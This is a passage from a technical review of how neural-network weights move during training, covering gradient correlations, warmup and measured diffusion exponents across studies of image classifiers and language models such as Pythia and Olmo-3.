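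Larger batches made the cosine more negative, as expected if noise hides part of the reversal. In models with 1 billion weights, the cosine was most negative at the largest of three batch sizes. Raising the learning rate partway through training also made the cosine more negative at first, but it then tended to move back towards its earlier value.

Weights can travel different distances with the same cosine of −0.04. If 4% of the squared update length lies in directions that reverse almost completely at each step and the rest diffuses freely, the oscillation reduces the diffusion rate by only 2%. In a gentle bowl with a = 0.08, the correlation at lag 1 is also −0.04, but the distance levels off within a few dozen steps.

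Adding momentum of 0.95 to the 130-million-weight run changed the median cosine between updates to +0.712, but momentum alone would make it positive.

The strong opposition between gradients in the GPT-2 warmup study probably involved oscillation too. Its batches were so large that the full gradient was stronger than the noise for almost all of training. For plain SGD in a bowl, once the weight has settled around the minimum, the mean squared full gradient is a/(2 − a) times the variance of the noise. It exceeds that variance only if a is above 1, which is also when the weight starts to overshoot the minimum. This argument doesn't carry over exactly to a variant of Lion with momentum, but a full gradient that is both strong and opposed to recent gradients is hard to explain without oscillation.

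The loss can keep falling while most of the gradient reverses at every step. In a small fully connected network trained on the full batch, Fong and Yang averaged the weights from each pair of consecutive steps, which cancels most of the oscillation. Late in training, the loss at these midpoints was about half the loss at the actual weights when training without momentum, and about two thirds when training with it. The weights were moving slowly towards lower loss while they oscillated.

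*Through the River* (2025) similarly describes language-model training as movement through a valley with steep sides and a nearly flat floor, where lasting progress happens along the floor. It cites experiments in which removing movement in the steep directions did not harm learning.

### Aligned gradients early in training

At the start of training, successive gradients are often positively correlated. One likely reason is that an untrained network makes similar mistakes on most examples. A new language model, for example, has not yet learned which words are common, so almost any text pushes its weights in the same direction.

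In the warmup study, Kosson and colleagues measured the ratio of the squared full gradient to the noise in a single example's gradient. This ratio started very high and fell during training. The later *OpenGNS* measurements of language models showed the same trend.

As long as the full gradient keeps its direction, the correlation between successive minibatch gradients equals the fraction of their mean squared length that comes from the full gradient. If that fraction is 0.9, a hundred steps of plain SGD move the weights about 95 step lengths, compared with only ten if the gradients were uncorrelated. Warmup, which starts training with a small learning rate, limits this nearly straight movement.

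AdamW's correction for the early steps makes the problem worse. It is right if every gradient is the same. For independent gradients, Kosson and colleagues show that it lengthens the step at time t by a factor of

√((1 + βᵗ)/(1 − βᵗ))

At β = 0.9, this is 4.4 on the first step and 1.4 on the tenth. If v is steady, the first gradient also contributes about three times as much in total as a later gradient, because the correction enlarges its share of several consecutive steps. Kosson and colleagues point out that dropping the correction for m would give early gradients the same total weight as later ones.

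Warmup was still needed after fixing either the update size or the angle by which each neuron's weights turned. Without it, the early steps still changed the network's internal activations much more than later ones. If the gradients of different examples agree, a step that changes the output for one example also changes it for many others in the same way. Reducing the step size according to the measured ratio of signal to noise made warmup unnecessary, although the final result was slightly worse. This supports the idea that warmup is needed partly because gradients are aligned, and not only because steps are long.

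*Collapse, Repair, and Drift* (2026) found a similar pattern when fine-tuning speech language models. Gradients from different dialects were fairly similar at first, but their cosine quickly fell, then fluctuated around zero in the successful runs. The paper warns that, in so many dimensions, cosines near zero are weak evidence about training.

Early alignment doesn't necessarily make every pair of successive gradients positively correlated. A full gradient can stay steady along a gentle slope while reversing in a steep direction, and the cosine between successive gradients combines both effects. Over many steps, the steady component contributes most to the distance the weights move.

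### Effects on long-run movement

The table compares the sources of correlation. It includes momentum, which affects only measurements of updates.

| Source | Sign | Lag | Effect on long-run movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffling examples each epoch | Negative | Up to one epoch | Cancels most of the noise's effect in flat directions; leaves steady drift unchanged |
| Overshooting in steep directions | Negative at odd lags, positive at even ones | From a few steps to many near the stability limit | Makes steps longer but adds almost no distance |
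| Gentle pull towards a minimum | Negative | About 1/(ηh) steps | Makes the distance level off |
| Steady full gradient, especially early in training | Positive | As long as its direction lasts | Makes distance grow almost in proportion to n |
| Momentum (updates only) | Positive | About 1/(1 − β) steps | None beyond what the diffusion rate already includes |

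## How far trained networks actually travel

The correlations between gradients are often too small to measure individually, but their combined effect on how far the weights move is easy to record. We save the weights at one step and again n steps later, then add up the squared changes in all the weights. Repeating this for many values of n, and ideally for many starting steps, gives the mean squared displacement.

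### Fitting an exponent

Researchers usually look for a power law:

mean squared displacement = A · nᶜ

On logarithmic axes, the plot of squared distance against the number of steps is a straight line whose slope is the diffusion exponent c. If the weights move twice as far in four times as many steps, the squared distance also quadruples, so c = 1, as in a random walk. Some papers instead report the exponent for distance, which is half as large. All exponents below are for squared distance, converted where necessary.

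How far the weights move depends on the coefficient A as well as the exponent c. In a random walk with AdamW, raising the learning rate tenfold multiplies A by 100 and leaves c at 1.

The starting step also matters, because distances from initialization include the fast early movement that distances from a late checkpoint leave out. Averaging over many starting steps smooths the curve but mixes different stages of training. The range of n affects the fit as well. With equally spaced checkpoints, 90 of the first 100 lags are more than ten intervals long, so a line fitted to all 100 mostly describes the longest spans.

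### A random landscape or a glass

In an early measurement, Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017, *Train longer, generalize better*) tracked how far an image classifier's weights moved from their initial values while the learning rate was still high. At every batch size, the distance grew roughly as log n, where n is the number of steps, which is much slower than a random walk. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 steps therefore added only about as much distance as going from 1,000 to 2,000. With logarithmic growth, the slope of squared distance against n on logarithmic axes is 2/ln n, which falls from 0.29 at 1,000 steps to 0.22 at 10,000.

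They explained this as a random walk on a random landscape. Suppose the loss has hills and valleys of all sizes, and moving a distance d means crossing barriers whose height is proportional to d. The time noise takes to carry the weights over a barrier grows exponentially with the barrier's height, so the number of steps n grows exponentially with d, and d grows as log n.

To check this, Hoffer and colleagues computed the loss at 1,000 random points around the initial weights. The typical difference in loss grew in proportion to distance, as the model requires. This is weak evidence for the model, because the difference would grow the same way on a smooth slope without barriers.

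They also mention a rival explanation that needs no barriers. In logistic regression, a simple classification method, once the model classifies every example correctly, the gradient shrinks exponentially as the weights grow. If a single weight w grows by e^(−w) per step, it drifts in one direction and reaches approximately log n after n steps, without any random walk.

Hoffer and colleagues used the distance weights travel to explain why large batches often gave worse accuracy. For the same number of epochs, a large batch means fewer steps, and the weights end up closer to where they started. On CIFAR-10, raising the batch size from 128 to 4,096 lowered the accuracy of a ResNet-44 from 92.8% to 86.1%. A higher learning rate and a change to the normalization layers raised it to 90.5%, and training for as many steps as with small batches brought it to 93.1%. This shows that the number of steps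 matters, but it doesn't show that distance is the reason, because the longer run also processed far more examples.

*Comparing Dynamics* (Baity-Jesi et al., 2018) compared training with the behaviour of glass. When a glass-forming material cools quickly, its particles keep rearranging, but more and more slowly, which physicists call ageing. Four image classifiers trained at constant learning rates also aged while their loss was falling. Their weights took longer to move a given distance when measured from a later starting step.

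In the smaller networks, ageing stopped once the loss was close to zero. Baity-Jesi and colleagues divided each displacement by the strength of the gradient noise at its starting step. The curves from different starting steps then roughly coincided and, at moderate lags, rose in proportion to n, as in a random walk. The team could not train their ResNet-18 long enough to see this clearly.

Dividing by the noise matters because the noise changes during training. Suppose the contributions are independent but their mean squared length falls as 1/√t, where t is the step number. The squared distance from the start after n steps then grows as √n. This exponent of 0.5 looks like strong subdiffusion, even though later contributions don't tend to reverse earlier ones.

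The comparison with glass is also evidence against barriers causing the slowdown. One of the four networks had a single hidden layer of 10,000 neurons and still aged, although theory suggests that the loss of such a wide network has no barriers. Baity-Jesi and colleagues attribute the aging to the growing number of flat directions that the weights encounter as the loss falls. When they cut the hidden layer to ten neurons, the loss stayed well above zero and the weights did move as in a glass. Barriers may therefore matter in networks that are too small for their task.

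### Superdiffusion, then subdiffusion

Chen, Qu and Gong (2021), in *Anomalous diffusion dynamics of learning in deep neural networks*, followed image classifiers through 500 epochs of plain SGD. They averaged displacements over starting steps within windows of 1,000 steps, because curves from a single starting step were too noisy. For a ResNet-14 on CIFAR-10, the exponent at longer lags was above 1 early in training and gradually fell, reaching 0.78 after about 21,000 steps. At a very low learning rate of 0.001, the exponent was 2 over the first 5,000 steps, so the weights moved in a nearly straight line.

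Chen and colleagues attribute the early superdiffusion to a fractal loss landscape, which is rough at every scale. Occasional very large gradients at its steepest points would push the weights out of poor minima. In their two-dimensional model of such a landscape, the diffusion exponent also fell from above 1 to below 1.

A smooth landscape can produce the same change. When Chen and colleagues tested weights descending a plain bowl, the exponent was close to 2. They considered this inconsistent with real networks, but the exponent falls below 1 once the weights reach the bottom of the bowl and become confined there. An exponent above 1 therefore doesn't imply large jumps, since a steady gradient is enough to produce it.

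To study the end of training, Kunin and colleagues took five image classifiers already trained on ImageNet and trained them for ten more epochs at a constant learning rate. The update size stayed nearly constant, and the squared distance from the starting weights kept growing as a power law, even in networks without normalization layers.

Their theory treats each direction as a bowl in which the weights can oscillate, with momentum acting as inertia. After they estimated one constant from a single run, the theory accurately predicted the update size for other learning rates, batch sizes and values of β. It also predicted how the exponent c should change with these settings, but not its value. In a ResNet-18, a higher learning rate or more momentum lowered c, which was above 1 for some settings and below 1 for others.

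In gently curved bowls, the gradient takes about (1 − β)/(ηh) steps to confine the weights along a direction of curvature h, where η is the learning rate and β is the momentum coefficient. With the default settings, η = 0.0001 and β = 0.9, this takes 1,000 steps for h = 1 and 100,000 steps for h = 0.01. A higher learning rate therefore confines the weights along more directions within the same run, so the total distance grows as a lower power of the number of steps.

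Kunin and colleagues conclude that a higher learning rate slows movement through weight space. The lower exponent alone doesn't support this, because a higher learning rate also increases A. In a simple bowl with constant noise and a small learning rate, raising that rate moves the weights farther over any number of steps.

They also found that the fitted exponent kept rising, though more and more slowly, as they included more of a run. A true power law would have the same exponent for any length of run. A random walk with a weak steady drift would produce this kind of rise, because the drift accounts for more of the distance as the run gets longer.

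### Diffusion on a fractal

A more recent explanation returns to fractals. Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, compare the region of low loss to a porous material such as a sponge. A particle wandering through a sponge keeps running into walls and dead ends, so it spreads more slowly than in open water. In their theory, the exponent for squared distance is

c = dₛ / ℓ

Here ℓ is the local learning coefficient, which measures how quickly the volume of acceptable weights shrinks as we demand a lower loss. The spectral dimension dₛ measures how quickly the random motion spreads into that volume.

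Three small language models continued training on their original data. The one with 33 million weights had ℓ = 39.3 and dₛ = 38.7, which gives an exponent of c = 0.98, so its weights moved almost like a normal random walk. The other two had exponents of 0.67 and 0.63. For three image classifiers the exponent was below 0.01, so a run ten times as long would move the weights only about 1% farther.

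The power laws fitted the measured distances very well, but this doesn't confirm the sponge. Hennick and De Baerdemacker did not measure dₛ separately. They calculated it by fitting the exponent c to the distances and multiplying it by ℓ, so their formula would reproduce any power law. Their theory does predict that dₛ cannot exceed ℓ, and their values are consistent with this. But because they calculated dₛ as cℓ, this only means that c is at most 1, which confinement in ordinary bowls also predicts.

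### Measurements on language models

Public checkpoints let researchers measure much larger models without retraining them. In *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025) used five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion weights. Between steps 120,000 and 130,000, the exponents were 1.1 for the smallest model and 0.83 to 0.92 for the others, close to the value for a random walk.

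The learning-rate schedule can account for most of the remaining difference. Pythia's learning rate followed a cosine curve down to a tenth of its peak at step 143,000, and fell by about a quarter over these 10,000 steps. Even independent contributions would give a fitted exponent of about 0.90 if they shrank in proportion to the learning rate.

Kishino and colleagues also measured how much the models' outputs changed, using the probabilities the models assigned to 10,000 texts. The corresponding exponents were 0.15 to 0.33. For a typical model, taking ten times as many steps multiplied the squared distance between weights by about 8 and the difference between outputs by only about 1.6. Most of the long-run movement therefore had little effect on what the models predicted. Kishino and colleagues point out that many different sets of weights give the same outputs, for example when two neurons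 are swapped.

*What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) measured how far the weights of Pythia and the 7-billion-weight model Olmo-3 had moved, working backwards from a late checkpoint. The distance exponents were 0.35 to 0.42, or 0.70 to 0.84 for squared distance. A falling learning rate can't explain these low values, because longer windows reach further back into steps with a higher learning rate, which should push the squared-distance exponent above 1. For Olmo-3, that exponent exceeded 1 only in windows of more than 400,000 steps, where it was about 2. Over shorter spans, some of the movement must have cancelled out.

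Shiromani also estimated how strongly these changes in the weights affected Olmo-3's predictions. On ordinary prose, the change over 814 steps had 4 to 15 times the effect of a random change of the same size. Over 30,000 steps or more, it had about the same effect as a random change. We would expect this if the weights soon stop spreading in steep directions, which affect the predictions most, but continue to spread in flat ones. On mathematics and code, the change over some long windows still had up to 25 times the effect of a random change, which Shiromani attributes to drift.

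These exponents don't show whether the weights move at the rate the optimizer's settings predict. *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) tests this in one layer of OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for programming trained at a constant learning rate η of 0.0003. It compares the root-mean-square change per weight with η√n, the distance AdamW's diffusion rate gives for a random walk of n steps.

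Over 1,000 steps, the weights moved 51% to 67% of the distance predicted by τ = η√C. Over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, they moved 65% of the predicted distance early in training and only 30% late in training. The early percentages are similar for short and long spans, so the distance grew roughly as √n, but with a lower diffusion rate than the formula gives. An exponent near 1 for squared distance therefore does not guarantee that the formula is accurate.

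If weights move 30% of the predicted distance, their squared distance is only 9% of the prediction. If the contributions had the predicted size, their correlations would have to add up to about −0.46, close to the −0.5 of weights completely confined in a bowl. Weight decay is unlikely to be the main cause of the shortfall, because the typical λ = 0.1 would still leave more than 70% of the distance after 25,000 steps. Wilam describes the movement as a walk in a region that tightens during training.

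The model's neurons nevertheless kept changing roles. For each of 169 Python constructs, Wilam identified the 5% of neurons that responded to it most strongly. All 169 sets were still changing when training ended after two trillion tokens, although the loss on the constructs Wilam could test had mostly stopped falling after the first 4% of training.

The table gives the measured exponents for squared distance.

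| Study | Networks | Part of training | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffer and colleagues | Image classifier | From initialization, high learning rate | Logarithmic; about 0.3 at 1,000 steps |
| Baity-Jesi and colleagues | Small image classifiers | Loss near zero | About 1 after adjusting for noise |
| Chen and colleagues | ResNet-14 | Early, then late | Above 1, then 0.78 |
| Kunin and colleagues | ResNet-18 | After convergence | Above or below 1, depending on settings |
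| Hennick and De Baerdemacker | Three small language models | Continued training | 0.63 to 0.98 |
| Hennick and De Baerdemacker | Three image classifiers | Late | Below 0.01 |
| Kishino and colleagues | Pythia | Steps 120,000 to 130,000 | 0.83 to 1.1 |
| Shiromani | Olmo-3 and Pythia | Backwards from a late checkpoint | 0.70 to 0.84; 2 for the longest Olmo-3 windows |

### One process with many exponents

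Some of these results differ because they come from different phases of training or from different schedules. A strong full gradient raises the exponent early on, and a falling learning rate lowers it when we measure forwards in time. Weight decay also lowers it, by limiting the direction's memory to 1/(ηλ) steps. At equilibrium, a walk that is free apart from weight decay has an exponent of 0.95 after a tenth of that many steps and 0.58 after all of them.

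Even with constant settings and no weight decay, the exponent can depend strongly on the span of steps measured. In the earlier example, 90% of the noise's squared length lies in directions with ηh = 0.01 and the other 10% in perfectly flat ones. The next table gives the average slope for this example over each tenfold range of steps, with the weights starting in equilibrium in the curved directions.

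| Steps | Exponent |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 0.98 |
| 10 to 100 | 0.84 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.76 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 0.97 |

The exponent dips while the weights become confined in the curved directions and recovers once the flat directions account for most of the distance. Researchers who measured different ranges of steps could therefore report normal diffusion, strong subdiffusion or anything in between for the same run. A real network has a wide range of curvatures, which would spread the dip over more steps and could make the plot of distance against steps look straight on logarithmic axes.

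An exponent such as 0.8 is therefore poor evidence for a fractal landscape or any other special mechanism. It would be stronger evidence if it stayed the same over several tenfold increases in the number of steps at a constant learning rate, and if the theory predicted its value in advance. None of these studies has shown both.

### Smooth curves and similarity maps

Some researchers compare the shape of the path with that of a random walk. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein showed that a long random walk in many dimensions looks smooth in a PCA plot. Component k contains 6/(π²k²) of the variance, so the first three contain about 61%, 15% and 7%. Over the course of the walk, the first component follows half a cosine wave and the second follows a full one. Plotting one against the other gives a parabola.

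A smooth curve therefore doesn't show whether training is making steady progress or following a random walk. Displacement is a much more sensitive test for drift than the plot. If we add a steady drift that has covered the same distance as the random part by the end, the first component's share of the variance rises only from 61% to about 73%, and the plot remains a smooth arc. But the squared distance is twice that of the random walk alone, and its growth exponent at the end is 1.5 instead of 1.

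To compare random walks with training, Singh and colleagues used similarity maps, which show the cosine between the weight vectors at every pair of checkpoints. In a random walk that starts at zero, the positions after m and n steps, with m smaller than n, share their first m steps, so their average dot product is mτ². Dividing by their typical lengths, τ√m and τ√n, gives a cosine of about √(m/n). For example, the positions after 1,000 and 4,000 steps have a cosine of about 0.5.

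Real weights don't start at zero, and if the initial vector is much longer than the distance moved, all the cosines are close to 1, whether the weights diffuse or move in a straight line. At equilibrium with weight decay, the cosine depends on the number of steps between two checkpoints rather than the ratio of their step counts. The map of cosines can show whether the weights are still moving away from their starting point or have reached equilibrium, but the length of the initial vector and weight decay affect it as much as the type of movement does.

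A path with no randomness can also match a random walk in both the PCA plot and the similarity map. If the weights take each step of length τ along a new axis, in a fixed order, their distance from the start after n steps is exactly τ√n. Both pictures are almost the same as for a random walk in many dimensions, because they depend only on dot products between positions. A close match is therefore evidence that the steps are nearly perpendicular to each other, but does not show that they are random.

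The angle between the net movements in successive epochs is more informative. It averages 90° if the movements are independent, less if the weights drift steadily, and more if they turn back. Singh and colleagues found obtuse angles, so each epoch's net movement partly reversed the previous one.
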